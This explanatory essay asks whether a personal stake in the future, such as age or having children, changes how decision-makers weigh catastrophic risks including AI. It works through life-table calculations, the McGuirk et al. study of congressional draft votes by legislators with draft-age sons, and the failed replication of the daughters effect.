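# Does a personal stake in the long-run future change how decision-makers weigh catastrophic risk?

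## What a personal stake is and how it could change a decision

Governments and companies regularly make decisions whose worst consequences, if they happen, will come decades later. Decision-makers differ in how much of that period they will live through, and in whether they have children who will live through more of it. Economists and political scientists have studied whether these differences change what people choose, mostly in ordinary matters such as legislative votes, town budgets and how companies use their money. Very little of this work concerns disasters, so applying it to the gravest risks, including those from artificial intelligence, takes some extrapolation.

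In June 2025, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, whether parenthood had changed how he thought about building advanced AI. His first child had been born four months earlier. Smith (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now* that, according to Altman, a lot of people had told him they were glad he had become a father because he would "make better decisions for humanity as a whole". Altman was more reserved, saying that he had "really wanted to get it right before" and still did.

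The well-wishers assumed that a father has something to lose that a childless man doesn't. Altman replied, in effect, that he didn't need that stake. Neither view is strong evidence, because the well-wishers were guessing and an executive whose former board had questioned his company's safety processes has an obvious incentive to say his motives were always good. In the same interview, he also said that fatherhood had "totally rewired" his priorities, which is hard to reconcile with an unchanged attitude to his work unless he mostly meant how he spends his time. It helps to separate the several things that "stake" can mean.

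### Terms

*Personal stake* here means what a decision-maker stands to gain or lose from an outcome, through their own remaining life or through their children and grandchildren. A *catastrophic risk* is a chance, often a small one, of harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, such as a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, a nuclear war, or an AI system that its makers can no longer control.

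Two traits are easy to confuse with a personal stake. *Risk preference* is how willing a person is to accept uncertainty for a possible gain. *Time preference*, or patience, is how much weight a person gives to later outcomes compared with earlier ones. A board member may vote to delay a dangerous product because she is thinking of her grandchildren or because she dislikes gambles of any kind, and an observer can't tell which from the vote alone.

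Economists measure patience and willingness to take risks with survey questions. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries for *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* and found that these traits vary more within countries than between them. Their patience score, described by Falk (2015) in *Preferences*, gives a weight of 0.71 to a series of choices between receiving money sooner or later, and 0.29 to people's own rating of how willing they are to wait. The risk score draws on choices about lotteries. These questions are very different from a decision about a pandemic, and a person could well be bold in answering them but cautious about a pandemic, or the reverse.

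Impatience, meaning caring less about an outcome because it comes later, also differs from the chance of dying before the outcome arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models the chance of dying directly and uses "pure time preference" only for impatience. Age changes the chance of dying whether or not it changes patience, so researchers who find that older people are less interested in the distant future still have to establish which of the two they have found.

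### Four routes from family or age to a decision

The simplest personal stake is a person's own survival. Someone who expects to be alive in 2050 can expect to live with the consequences of today's choices, while someone now aged 80 will almost certainly have died by then. If this motivates people, the effect should vary with age, health and how far off the danger is, but not with whether they have children.

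Decision-makers who care about their descendants care about people who will outlive them. The *legacy hypothesis* is the claim that having children makes people care more about the state of the world after their own death. It predicts that parents care more about this than childless people of the same age, and that the gap closes when a particular danger no longer threatens the child.

Parents also learn from their children. This *socialisation effect* changes the parent's views rather than what the parent stands to lose. The economist Ebonya Washington found in 2008 that US legislators with more daughters voted more liberally, particularly on reproductive rights. In *No Kin In The Game*, a study of congressional votes on the military draft, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) interpret her result as a change in preferences that comes from raising a girl. The change in views should last after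 the child has grown up and moved away.

Having a child also changes a parent's daily circumstances, which could affect decisions regardless of any concern for the future. A new parent sleeps badly, needs a steady income, and may turn down a promotion or stay in a safe job. Munis (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine has "fallen to crap"*, reports that Altman had given up his regular weightlifting and meditation and expected life to be "chaotic for a few years". He also said that other activities now had to clear a much higher bar to get his time. Someone in that position might take fewer risks at work, or might pay less attention to the risks they have to assess. Either effect should appear in many kinds of decisions and fade as the children get older.

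Real cases mix the routes. Fox News reported that Altman told an interviewer his feelings about algorithmic feeds and iPads in small children's hands had "changed hugely", and mentioned watching children a little older than his own who could not part with the device. That sounds like something a parent learns, but he also now has a stake, because his son could end up the same way.

Researchers can sometimes separate the effect of a personal stake from the effect of learning about the issue by looking at people who lose the stake but keep the knowledge. For example, when a son passes the upper age limit for military conscription, his father no longer risks losing him to the draft but still knows what he learned about it.

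### How much stake does a person have?

For the routes that run through survival, one's own or one's children's, a rough formula is enough to show what age and family do:

S = p + a × (c₁ + c₂ + …)

Here S is a person's stake in an event T years away, p is that person's own chance of being alive then, and each c is the chance that one of the children will be. The weight the person gives a child relative to themselves is a. At a = 0 only their own survival matters to them, and at a = 1 a child's survival matters as much as their own.

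The survival chances can come from an official life table. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the number of people, out of 100,000 at birth, who would reach each age if 2024 death rates applied throughout their lives. The chance of surviving from one age to another is the number alive at the later age divided by the number alive at the earlier one. For an event 25 years away, with a set at 0.5, a childless 40-year-old would have to reach 65. The table has 96,428 people alive at 40 and 84,133 at 65, so the stake is 84,133 / 96,428, or 0.87. A childless 72-year-old would have to reach 97. The table has 75,173 people alive at 72 and 5,895 at 97, so the stake is 0.08.

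If the 72-year-old has two children, both aged 40 for simplicity, each child has a 0.87 chance of being alive. Half of that counts toward the parent's stake, so the two children add 0.87 and bring the total to 0.95. That is slightly more than the childless 40-year-old's 0.87. If the children were 42 and 45, the total would be 0.91, which is still larger.

| Decision-maker (a = 0.5) | Event in 10 years | Event in 25 years | Event in 40 years |
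|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, no children | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Aged 72, no children | 0.71 | 0.08 | about 0 |
| Aged 72, two children aged 40 | 1.68 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Aged 40, children aged 5 and 10 | 1.97 | 1.86 | 1.56 |

In theory, then, having children can close most or all of the gap that age creates between a 72-year-old and a childless 40-year-old. How much depends heavily on a, which nobody has measured for decisions of this kind. With two children, the gap at 25 years disappears once a reaches about 0.46. With one child and a = 0.5, the 72-year-old reaches 0.51, a little over half of the way. A 40-year-old with young children is still far ahead unless grandchildren also count. Four grandchildren, aged 5 and 10 in each family and weighted at 0.25 each, would raise the 72-year-old to 1.93.

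The time until the event matters at least as much as family does. For an event ten years away, the childless 72-year-old has a stake of 0.71 against 0.97, a modest difference. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a decade therefore has much less reason to worry about the age of the people in charge than someone who expects it in 2060.

These are averages for the whole US population. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses 2023 death rates, gives a 72-year-old's chance of living to 97 as about 0.05 for men and 0.09 for women. Both tables use a single year's death rates, so they don't account for medical progress. People who reach high office are also probably healthier than average, which would raise the older person's figures somewhat.

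Suppose that a precaution requires a sacrifice today and lowers the chance of a disaster in year T by an amount q. If S is the personal stake and L is the loss that the disaster would mean for each person who counts, then the largest sacrifice justified on family grounds alone is q × S × L. The childless 40-year-old should therefore accept a sacrifice about eleven times as large as the childless 72-year-old would. Impatience reduces both amounts. At 3% a year, the rate that Bostrom treats as medium, a loss 25 years away counts for a little under half as much as a loss today. If both people are equally patient, the ratio stays at about eleven.

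The main omission from this sum is everyone outside the decision-maker's family. If each stranger has one billionth of the weight one gives oneself, the roughly eight billion people now alive add more to S than any family in the table. A personal stake would hardly affect a decision-maker who added up lives this way. The case for caring about officials' ages and families rests on the suspicion that most people don't weigh strangers' lives like this.

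### Three views of what the stake does

The formula also doesn't determine whether a stake makes someone more or less cautious, since S multiplies any good that might come in year T as well as the harm. One view is that a stake encourages care by reducing *moral hazard*, the taking of more risk because someone else bears the consequences. Supporters can cite McGuirk and colleagues' finding that legislators with draft-age sons were less willing to vote for conscription. A more sceptical view is that a stake matters little compared with re-election, party and ideology, which most empirical research on legislators uses to explain their votes. A short remaining life may even favour taking risks. On a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, Bostrom compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

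### Why parents and childless people are hard to compare

Comparing the decisions of parents and non-parents may not show the effect of having children, because of selection bias. People who have children, or who reach office, may have differed from others beforehand. Those who become parents may already have been more religious, better off or more attached to their home town, and any of these could affect how they vote on a dam or a defence budget. Selection could also hide a real effect. If people who expect a terrible future are less likely to have children, then parents as a group start out less worried than the childless, and a survey could find no difference even though each parent had grown more worried on having a child.

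Using a child's sex avoids much of this problem, as long as parents leave it to chance. Researchers can compare parents of sons with parents of daughters of the same age and treat the child's sex as nearly random. Couples who badly want a boy may keep having children until they get one, so it makes sense to compare families of the same size, as McGuirk and colleagues do. The method works only for questions that affect sons and daughters differently, such as the draft or access to abortion. Most catastrophes would harm both, and the comparison can't show the effect of having a child rather than none.

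*Panel data*, meaning repeated observations of the same people, let researchers compare each person with their earlier self. This removes the effects of anything that stays fixed, such as upbringing or a settled ideology. But income, seniority and sleep can also change around the birth of a child, and the comparison alone does not remove their effects.

Panels also help researchers study age. A 35-year-old and a 70-year-old differ in how old they are, which may produce an *age effect*, and in when they grew up, which may produce a *cohort effect*. Data from a single point in time can't separate the two. Following the same people as they get older holds their year of birth fixed, though the effects of a war or recession that hits everyone at once can still be mistaken for effects of ageing.

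For the effects of who holds office, the usual tool is the *close-election design*. Lee (2005), in *Randomized Experiments from Non-random Selection in U.S. House Elections*, gave the reasoning. A candidate's vote share depends on talent, money and much else, but also on some element of luck, and for candidates who end up right at the threshold luck settles who wins. Places where one kind of candidate barely won should therefore resemble places where that kind barely lost, almost as if someone had tossed a coin. More than a hundred published articles now apply the idea to politicians' characteristics, by the count of Marshall (2024), in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*

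The coin toss is between two people who differ in many ways, however, and *Seeing Like a District*, a later article on the method, points out that the comparison does nothing to isolate the characteristic of interest from the winner's other characteristics. Selection into close races can make this problem worse. A 35-year-old who runs level with a 70-year-old incumbent has probably made up for a lack of experience with something else, perhaps energy or a lot of money, and brings that into office too. So a close-election study of young mayors can show what tends to happen when voters elect the sort of young candidate who gets into a close race, but it can't by itself show how much of that comes from the mayor having forty more years to live.

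## The case that people decide more carefully when their own family bears the cost

The idea that a personal stake makes people more careful comes largely from arguments about war, because the people who decide to go to war seldom fight in it. Leaders who share in the gains while others die have a reason to start or prolong a war, even if their country as a whole loses by it. People who worry about this moral hazard expect the same leaders to choose more carefully when their own families are at risk.

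In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that citizens who had to consent to a war would be "very cautious in commencing such a poor game", since they would have to do the fighting, pay for it and repair the damage afterwards (quoted in *Immanuel Kant on War and Peace*, an essay on Libertarianism.org). US congressmen applied the argument to themselves in April 1917, while debating a draft for the First World War. McGuirk and colleagues recount that Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed making members of Congress subject to the draft too. Frank Clark of Florida, who supported him, thought it cowardly to "send young boys to do the fighting, while our precious hides are exempt". The House voted the amendment down, 130 to 86.

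The economists Jackson and Morelli formally model this argument in *Political Bias and War* (2007). They define a leader's bias by comparing the leader's own ratio of risk to reward with the country's. Suppose a war costs a country 80 and has an even chance of bringing it gains worth 100. On average the country loses 30. A ruler who takes 10% of the gains and bears 2% of the costs can expect to gain 5 and lose 1.6, and so would benefit from the war. If the ruler also bore 10% of the costs, the expected gain of 5 would come with a cost of 8, and the ruler would want to avoid the war for the same reason as everyone else.

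Jackson and Morelli show that if neither country's leader is biased and both countries can rely on a peace treaty, some payment from one to the other will always leave both better off than fighting. With enough bias, sometimes no payment can prevent the war.

### Sons, daughters and the draft

It is hard to test whether real politicians respond to their own share of the cost. If a senator takes money from an arms manufacturer and then votes for war, the money may have bought the vote, or the manufacturer may have given it because the senator was already a hawk. A good test needs a private cost that varies for reasons unrelated to the politician's opinions or voters. McGuirk and colleagues found such a cost in the US military draft, which conscripted only men.

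They write a legislator's preferred vote as a weighted average of four positions:

V = α₁M + α₂P + α₃F + θR

M is what the typical voter in the district wants, P is the national party's line, F is the legislator's own fixed ideology, and R is whatever serves the legislator privately. The weights add up to one. Most research on Congress leaves out R, which amounts to assuming that its weight, θ, is zero. If θ is above zero, a change in R alone should change how legislators vote, and a son's exposure to the draft is such a change.

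McGuirk and colleagues collected 248 votes on conscription for which Congress recorded each member's choice. The votes took place between 1917 and 1974, a period that included both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. The researchers used newspaper reports to work out which side of each vote favoured the draft, because a measure's wording did not always make this clear. For example, isolationists backed a 1917 amendment to let the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days, because the original bill went straight to conscription without asking for volunteers. Of the 248 votes, 140 were clear enough to use, 106 in the Senate and 34 in the House.

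To identify legislators' children, the researchers searched census records from 1870 to 1940 and, for younger members, obituaries and biographies. They found 5,737 children of 2,287 legislators. These legislators cast 26,373 votes in the 140 roll calls, about 58% of them in favour of the draft.

Most of the roll calls concerned who should fight in a war that the country had already entered or was preparing for, and very few concerned whether to go to war. Members voted on raising an army by conscription in 1917, on keeping draftees in service for longer in 1941, on renewing the draft during the Korean War, and on how many men the army could call up in 1972 and 1973. A few votes dealt more directly with the war itself, including a failed attempt in the Senate in 1971 to withdraw entirely from southeast Asia.

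A child's sex is close to random, so McGuirk and colleagues could treat it as a natural experiment. They compared members of Congress who had the same number of sons and the same number of daughters but differed in whether a child of draft age was a boy. The two groups did not differ significantly in party, age, income, length of service or the share who were senators.

Legislators with a draft-age son voted for the draft 56% of the time, against 63% for those with a draft-age daughter and no draft-age son. Adjusting for family size widens the gap to 11 percentage points. It falls to between 7 and 8 points when comparing only legislators voting on the same measure, hence the study's headline range of 7 to 11 points. These estimates cover 1,427 legislators and 103 roll calls. They exclude 37 votes on changing the draft's age limits, for which a separate analysis gave an effect of similar size.

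Members with draft-age daughters may also have worried about the draft. Among members who had only daughters, support for the draft was 61% when a daughter was of draft age and 67% when none was. McGuirk and colleagues attribute this gap to worry about sons-in-law. If they are right, comparing parents of sons with parents of daughters understates how much a child's exposure matters.

### What happened when the son grew too old

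McGuirk and colleagues used the draft's upper age limit to separate the effect of a personal stake from the effect of what members of Congress had learned. Among members with exactly one son, they compared votes cast when he was just below the limit with votes cast when he was just above it. Support for the draft was 18.8 points higher above the limit. For members with one daughter, the difference was less than half a point.

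They also followed individual members over time. In the year after a youngest son passed the limit, support rose by 12.5 points relative to members whose youngest child was a daughter. The later estimates vary widely, at 3.5 points after two years, 12.3 after three and 4.5 after five or more, and most have margins of error that include zero. The average from the year of the limit onward is about 7 points, close to the size of the original drop. McGuirk says in Tufts Now, his university's magazine, that support returned to its earlier level as soon as sons aged out. The average fits that account, but the yearly estimates are too noisy to show how quickly support returned.

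The recovery carries much of the argument, because a lesson learned from a son's situation should have outlasted his exposure.

### How the estimates changed between drafts

McGuirk and colleagues revised the study for almost six years before the *Journal of Political Economy* published it in 2023. The main effect looks smaller in the last version than in the first because they switched from percentages of the average to percentage points.

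| Version | Fall in support with a draft-age son | Rise when the son passes the age limit | Re-election with a draft-age son |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 10–17% of the average (6–10 points) | 16 points | More likely, by about 12 points, across all the wars |
| April 2020 | 10–17% of the average | About a quarter of the average | More likely when the draft was less popular |
| June 2021 | 10–17% of the average | 10.7 points | Less likely in the First World War, no clear difference in the Cold War |
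| April 2023 | 7–11 points (12–19% of the average) | 18.8 points | Less likely in the First World War, no clear difference later |

The published abstract by McGuirk and colleagues gives the same 7 to 11 points as the April 2023 revision, the source of the other figures here. The main result was therefore stable and, if anything, grew slightly.

The age-limit result was less settled. In the first version of their paper, McGuirk and colleagues found that support for conscription fell by 12 points when a daughter passed the limit, although daughters were never liable. Several tests using arbitrary age limits also gave large "effects" for daughters. That version included members with several children and used whichever child was closest to the limit. The final version keeps only members with one son or one daughter, and the false result for daughters disappears. Restricting the sample makes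 sense, since a second son makes it unclear when the danger ends. But the size of the jump clearly depends on such choices, and 18.8 points is best taken as the top of a range that starts at about 11.

McGuirk and colleagues also became firmer in their interpretation. Their April 2020 draft framed the alternative as empathy for other families. In June 2021 they thought that what members learned from having an exposed son also mattered, because the jump was bigger when they did not limit the comparison to changes within each member. In the final version they conclude that self-interest explains the pattern.

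### Party and voters

Having a draft-age son affected how members of Congress voted on the draft about as much as belonging to the president's party did. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that members were 11 points more likely to support the draft when the president was from their party. The estimate comes from the 1969 transition from Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, to Richard Nixon, a Republican, which changed the president's party while members' ideology stayed the same. Nixon had campaigned on ending the draft and then asked Congress to extend it.

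They also roughly estimate θ, the weight on private interest. In an earlier study of senators, the economist Steven Levitt estimated weights of around 0.13 on party and 0.60 on the senator's own ideology. Scaling the effect of a son to the effect of party gives a θ of about 0.11. So ideology seems to have counted for more than five times as much as private interest, even when that interest was a son's life.

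Small shifts can still change outcomes when votes are close. Of the 88 roll calls in the main sample that went in favour of conscription, McGuirk and colleagues calculate that 30 would have gone the other way if every member had had a draft-age son. These include votes on a 1970 attempt to replace the draft with better-paid volunteers and the 1971 attempt to leave southeast Asia. They counted the votes on which members with draft-age sons opposed the majority. Only 19 of the 88 were decided by less than their main estimate of the effect, 7.6 points, so 30 may be too high. Both counts assume that leaders would have brought the same bills to a very different Congress.

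Voters also mattered. Public support for the draft fell from about 70% in 1945 to about 20% in 2003, and during Korea and Vietnam senators facing re-election were about 5 points less likely to vote for it than colleagues who were not. When the draft was popular, members with draft-age sons seem to have lost support because of their votes. In the First World War, they were 28 points less likely to win their next election. That is a surprisingly large effect, given that having a draft-age son changed about one vote in ten. It comes from only 229 legislators, so chance or some other difference between the groups probably accounts for part of it. McGuirk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other changes over the century.

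### Evidence from outside Congress

McGuirk and colleagues have made their data and code public, but no independent replication seems to have appeared. One would be useful, because Washington's finding that daughters made congressmen more liberal did not show up again in later Congresses, according to *Having daughters might not move politicians' votes on women's issues* (2023).

Other studies also suggest that self-interest affects people's views of war, though mostly when they face the danger themselves. The Vietnam draft lottery assigned men's risk at random by date of birth. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker, and separately Daniel Bergan, found that people with greater exposure to the draft turned sharply against the war. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in an experiment that Americans support a war less when it might bring conscription. Seth Benzell and Kevin Cooke argue that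 marriages and blood ties among European monarchs helped make wars between their countries less frequent, though in that case the relative at risk was on the other side.

The political scientists Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver found in 2002 that, between 1816 and 1992, the United States was less likely to start military disputes when more of its political elite were veterans. Once a dispute had begun, though, a higher share of veterans was associated with greater use of force. Most politicians who have served are too old to fight again, so their service gives them knowledge and attitudes but little personal risk. If experience of war makes leaders more reluctant to start one, that effect can last after the personal danger has passed, unlike the effect on legislators whose sons aged out. The two findings are compatible, since fighting in a war presumably teaches more than worrying about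 one, but they make it hard to say that only a current stake matters.

### Concern for the public or for one's own

The draft votes look much more like parents protecting their children than parents who had come to care more about the public. The recovery after a son aged out is one reason to think so. Another comes from a second method McGuirk and colleagues used to check their coding of the votes. They picked out well-known hawks and doves in each chamber and counted a vote as hawkish if a member sided with most of the hawks against most of the doves. On draft measures, members with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 points less hawkish, but on roughly 1,800 other roll calls where hawks and doves split, the difference was close to zero. If these members had become more worried about war in general, they should have been less hawkish on those votes too.

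A parent may protect a child by shifting the risk to another family. In 1940 Congress debated whether the draft should cover men aged 21 to 31 or men aged 21 to 45. The *New York Times* reported at the time that raising 800,000 men would take about one in thirteen of the narrower group but only one in twenty-three of the wider one. A congressman with a 22-year-old son could therefore make his son safer by voting to extend the draft to older men. McGuirk and colleagues left such members out of their analysis of votes on the age limits because it wasn't clear which limits served their interests. Their study therefore can't show whether parents acted on this incentive.

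Protecting one's own child can also be the wrong decision for the country. In August 1941, four months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House voted 203 to 202 to keep draftees in service longer. If one more member had voted no to bring a son home, the army would have begun losing trained men just before the country went to war. The moral hazard argument assumes that leaders without a stake are too willing to risk lives, and that was probably true in Vietnam. But in 1941, the members who were less willing to support the draft because of their sons seem to have made the worse choice for everyone else.

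"More carefully" therefore needs some qualification. A stake made members more careful about the danger to the person they loved, but more careful on the public's behalf only when the two interests coincided.

### From the draft to a catastrophe

When a catastrophe would kill everyone, a parent's private interest and the public interest coincide. A father could get his son out of the draft through a deferment, a place in the National Guard or a wider age range, but nobody can save their own child from human extinction without saving everybody else's. This is the best argument that the draft result carries over to extinction risk, because the selfish motive that distorted votes on conscription would lead a parent to protect the public as well.

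Even a small risk to their sons was enough to change how legislators voted. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man registered for the draft had about a 0.2% chance of dying in battle, and a legislator's son probably had less, since privileged families often avoided service. By one count, only 26 sons of legislators served in Vietnam. If people took seriously a 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, they would see each of their children facing a risk five times as great as that 0.2%. Legislators also changed their votes even though a single vote rarely decides a roll call.

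The draft differed in other ways that probably made it easier to act on. Nobody disputed that soldiers die, whereas experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is likely or even possible, so a parent who wants to build the technology can side with the optimists. Members of Congress would also have known colleagues whose sons had died in war. Edward Pou of North Carolina lost a son in France in the First World War, and John Murdock of Arizona lost one in 1943. A vote against the draft was also plainly connected to a son's safety, while the link between a vote on testing rules for AI models and a child's survival is indirect and uncertain.

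The danger was also close in time. McGuirk and colleagues counted a son as exposed from four years below the minimum draft age, because the estimated effect grew as they included younger boys up to that point and shrank when they added a fifth year. Wartime drafts lasted 4.6 years on average, so members of Congress seem to have looked about as far ahead as the danger was likely to reach. The study therefore contains no evidence about how parents weigh a threat 25 years away.

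Extinction would threaten both sons and daughters, so comparing legislators who have sons with those who have daughters can't show how a shared danger affects votes. McGuirk and colleagues also didn't collect data on grandchildren, who would be many older legislators' main stake in the long-run future.

Moral hazard remains even when a decision-maker's family would die with everyone else's, because a very large prize can outweigh that reason for caution. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, a leader can be biased by taking a larger share of the gains than of the costs. Suppose an executive would gain a thousand times as much as the average citizen if a dangerous AI system works, and lose the same as anyone else if it doesn't. The executive's bias is 1,000. Under the stake formula used earlier, having two children who each count half as much as the executive would about double the loss, reducing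 the bias to 500. The true figure would be much lower because each additional gain is worth less to someone who is already rich, although the children would also share in the gains, which would raise it.

Most catastrophes would fall short of extinction, and in many of them, as in a military draft, some families could escape the harm. In a severe pandemic or a breakdown of food supplies, a rich or powerful family could buy isolation, medical care or a safer place to live. Having children would then give an official a strong reason to protect those children but a weaker reason to prevent the disaster.

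## The case that party, office and incentives outweigh family

An official's vote seldom makes much difference to the official's own children, even when the danger is large. Suppose a legislator believes there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and that a safety bill would reduce it to 0.9%. If there is one chance in a thousand that her vote decides the bill, voting for it lowers each of her children's risk of dying by one in a million. McGuirk and colleagues note that a registered man's 0.2% risk of dying in battle was about 17 times an American's risk of dying in a traffic accident in 2019. By that measure, one in a million is about an American's risk of dying in traffic over three days.

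A legislator's party rewards or punishes her for how she votes, whether or not the bill passes. If the leaders oppose it, defying them hurts her career even when the bill fails by a hundred votes. A parent who loved her children above everything could therefore still vote with her party, because defying it would do her career serious harm and hardly protect her children.

The argument weakens as the deciding body gets smaller. If each of the other six members of a seven-person board is equally likely to vote either way, the seventh member's vote decides the outcome 31% of the time. The same vote would lower each child's risk by about one in 3,200, more than two and a half years' worth of road risk.

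The behavior of legislators with draft-age sons also suggests that people don't reason this coldly. A father may be unwilling to vote to conscript his own son, even if his vote wouldn't change the result.

### What keeping office is worth

McGuirk and colleagues use a model from the economist Timothy Besley to work out when a private interest will lose out to a career. Some politicians in the model give no weight to private benefits and always vote as the voters want. The others defy the voters only if the private benefit, r, is large enough:

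r > β(μ + E)

E is the value of holding office, in status and material rewards, μ is the average private benefit that another term would bring, and β is the weight the politician gives to the next term compared with this one. Voters remove anyone they catch voting against them, so the right-hand side, β(μ + E), is what the politician gives up. If E is 10, μ is 2 and β is 0.9, a family interest has to be worth more than 10.8 to change the vote. A politician in a last term has nothing to give up, so any private interest is enough to change the vote. If the model is right, family should matter most among officials who are about to retire.

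There is good evidence that legislators respond to voters. According to McGuirk and colleagues, the economist Grant Miller found in 2008 that US legislators moved towards women's policy preferences immediately after women won the vote. Most of those men presumably already had wives, and many had daughters, so family ties probably don't explain the shift. Senators facing re-election also followed public opinion on the draft, leaning towards conscription in the First World War and away from it in the Cold War.

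Costa, Greenlee and colleagues (2019) argue in *Family Ties?* that party leaders can reward loyalty through their control over committee seats, staffing, campaign money and what comes to a vote, and that ordinary members have little room to disobey.

Parenthood also varies too little among legislators to explain much of their disagreement. In the draft study, 87% of the members whose families McGuirk and colleagues could trace had at least one child. The figure for the 1997–1999 Congress was 86%.

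### Caring about the future without children

The vote that lowers one child's risk of death by one in a million lowers everyone else's by the same amount, which saves 8,000 lives on average across about eight billion people. A legislator who counts strangers' lives has a very strong reason to vote for the safety bill, while one who counts only her own family has almost none. Even if she gives each stranger a thousandth of the weight she gives one of her children, strangers together outweigh two children by four million to one. On this reasoning, a childless official who cares a little about strangers has more reason to be careful than a devoted parent who cares only about her family.

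It is hard to establish whether impartial concern motivates real officials. Members of Congress with a draft-age daughter and no draft-age son still voted against the draft 37% of the time, so opposition didn't require a son in danger. But these members may have been following their party, their voters or their dislike of a particular war. Impartial concern is also easy to claim and hard to check, whereas anyone can find out whether an official has children. That may be why people find a personal stake reassuring, even if impartial concern would lead to better decisions.

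### The rise and fall of the daughters effect

For years the best evidence that family affects ordinary politics was the "daughters effect". In *Female Socialization*, Washington (2008) tested whether children influence their parents much as neighbours or friends do. Across the four Congresses from 1997 to 2005, she compared members of the House of Representatives who had the same number of children but different numbers of daughters. She measured their voting with scorecards from the American Association of University Women, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and the National Right to Life Coalition.

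The Wilson Quarterly's *The Daughters Vote* reports that among members of Congress with two children, those with one daughter averaged nine points higher on NOW's 100-point scale than those with two sons, and those with two daughters averaged 18 points higher still. Washington found a similar pattern in both parties, in every Congress she examined and on all three scorecards, and it was strongest on reproductive rights. She speculated that legislators think about how a vote will affect people they know.

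Costa and colleagues looked for the same effect among male members of the five Congresses from 2007 to 2017. Once they took party into account, having a daughter predicted neither members' votes on women's issues nor the bills they co-sponsored. The result fitted their expectation that tighter party control might leave less room for a father's sympathies, and it seemed to show party overriding family.

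Green, Hyman-Metzger, Sood and Michelle Zee then tested that explanation with data from earlier Congresses (*Replication Materials For "Revisiting a Natural Experiment"*). If party loyalty had suppressed the effect, the effect should have been larger in the 1980s, when the parties were less polarised. They covered twenty Congresses from 1981 to 2021, including eight before Washington's four and eight after. According to *Having daughters might not move politicians' votes on women's issues*, they reproduced both earlier results, so neither team had miscalculated. But they found no effect before or after Washington's period, and concluded that her finding was "a statistical aberration".

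If fathers of daughters voted like everyone else even in the early 1980s, there was probably no family effect for the parties to override. That weakens both the claim that families shape votes and the claim that parties overrode that influence.

### How a sound design can produce a chance result

A child's sex is close to random, but randomness makes two groups alike only on average over many repetitions. In a single legislature, members with two girls can differ a good deal from members with two boys by chance. Suppose 120 members have exactly two children, so that about 30 have two girls and 30 have two boys. Suppose also that each member is equally likely to score 90 or 10 on a scorecard, regardless of their children's sex. The two groups' averages will still differ by ten points or more 37% of the time, and by 20 points or more about 5% of the time.

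The raw gap in Washington's data between members with two girls and members with two boys was 27 points. With the made-up numbers above, a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time, so small groups alone don't explain it. The other part of the explanation is that researchers can make many comparisons.

If children have no effect on anything, each test at the usual significance threshold has a 5% chance of appearing to find one. Across twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Across a hundred, the chance of at least one result as rare as the 27-point gap is nearly 50%. These tests can be spread across many teams, each trying one reasonable idea, and if journals prefer positive results, readers mainly see the false findings.

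The agreement across Washington's scorecards and Congresses is weaker evidence than it looked, because the twelve comparisons (three scorecards in each of four Congresses) were not independent. Many of the same members sat in successive Congresses, and a member who scores well with one women's organisation usually scores well with another. If the fathers of daughters who sat in 1997 happened to be more liberal than their colleagues, that difference would show up in all twelve comparisons. Green and colleagues found that the members Washington studied showed the effect consistently over time while other legislators didn't, which is the pattern a chance difference among those members would produce. Daughters may instead have influenced that group and no other, but it is hard to see why.

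### Daughters outside Congress

Research on the general public is also mixed. A British study linked daughters to left-wing views, while an American one linked them to support for the Republicans. Lee and Conley (2014), in *Does the Gender of Offspring Affect Parental Political Orientation?*, used surveys from 36 countries and found that the sex of the first child had no effect on parents' party or ideology. They suggested that chance and publication bias might explain the conflicting results.

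They looked only at first children because a child's sex can be related to the parents' politics even among families of the same size. Suppose conservative couples with two girls try again for a boy, while liberal couples stop at two children regardless of sex. Every two-child family with two girls would then be liberal, and daughters would seem to have made their parents more liberal. This could have contributed to Washington's result, though it should also have produced an effect in the other sixteen Congresses unless couples' habits changed.

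Clayton, de Kadt and Dumas (2022), in *Daughters Do Not Affect Political Beliefs in a New Democracy*, studied more than 7,500 South Africans and found that having a daughter as the first child had no clear effect on four of five outcomes. On the fifth, these parents were three percentage points less supportive of abortion in cases of birth defects, the opposite of the usual finding. That result was significant only at the 10% level, and with five independent outcomes there is a 41% chance that at least one will reach that level by luck.

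However, Clayton and colleagues also counted fourteen earlier studies in Western countries, eleven of which found that daughters moved parents in a feminist direction. *The first-daughter effect* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in Japan which found that fathers whose first child was a girl held more equal views of gender roles. Publication bias could explain some of these findings, but perhaps not all. Daughters may well change what some fathers think about women's rights, but the evidence that they change how legislators vote is much weaker.

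### Whether the draft finding could be another accident

The draft study relies on the sex of children and appeared in a leading economics journal, two features that also made the daughters effect look convincing. Researchers can't extend it to later Congresses, as Green and colleagues did with Washington's study, because the United States stopped drafting men in 1973. A country that still has conscription would be the best place to test it again. The main estimate is also only moderately precise. When McGuirk and colleagues compared members voting on the same measure, the gap was 7.6 points, about twice its standard error of 3.7.

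But the draft study can rule out the kind of luck that seems to have misled Washington. If the fathers of daughters in one Congress happen to be liberal, the same bias will affect all their votes. A son is liable to the draft in some years and not in others, so McGuirk and colleagues could compare the votes that each of 711 members cast before and after a child moved into or out of draft age. Support for the draft was 6 to 11 points lower when a member had a son of draft age. Members who were simply doves by temperament couldn't have produced this difference, because they would have opposed the draft throughout.

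McGuirk and colleagues' check using known hawks and doves also covered draft votes outside the main sample. On those votes, members with exposed sons were 4 to 9 points less hawkish, but the differences were statistically significant only when the researchers compared each member's votes with that member's own other votes.
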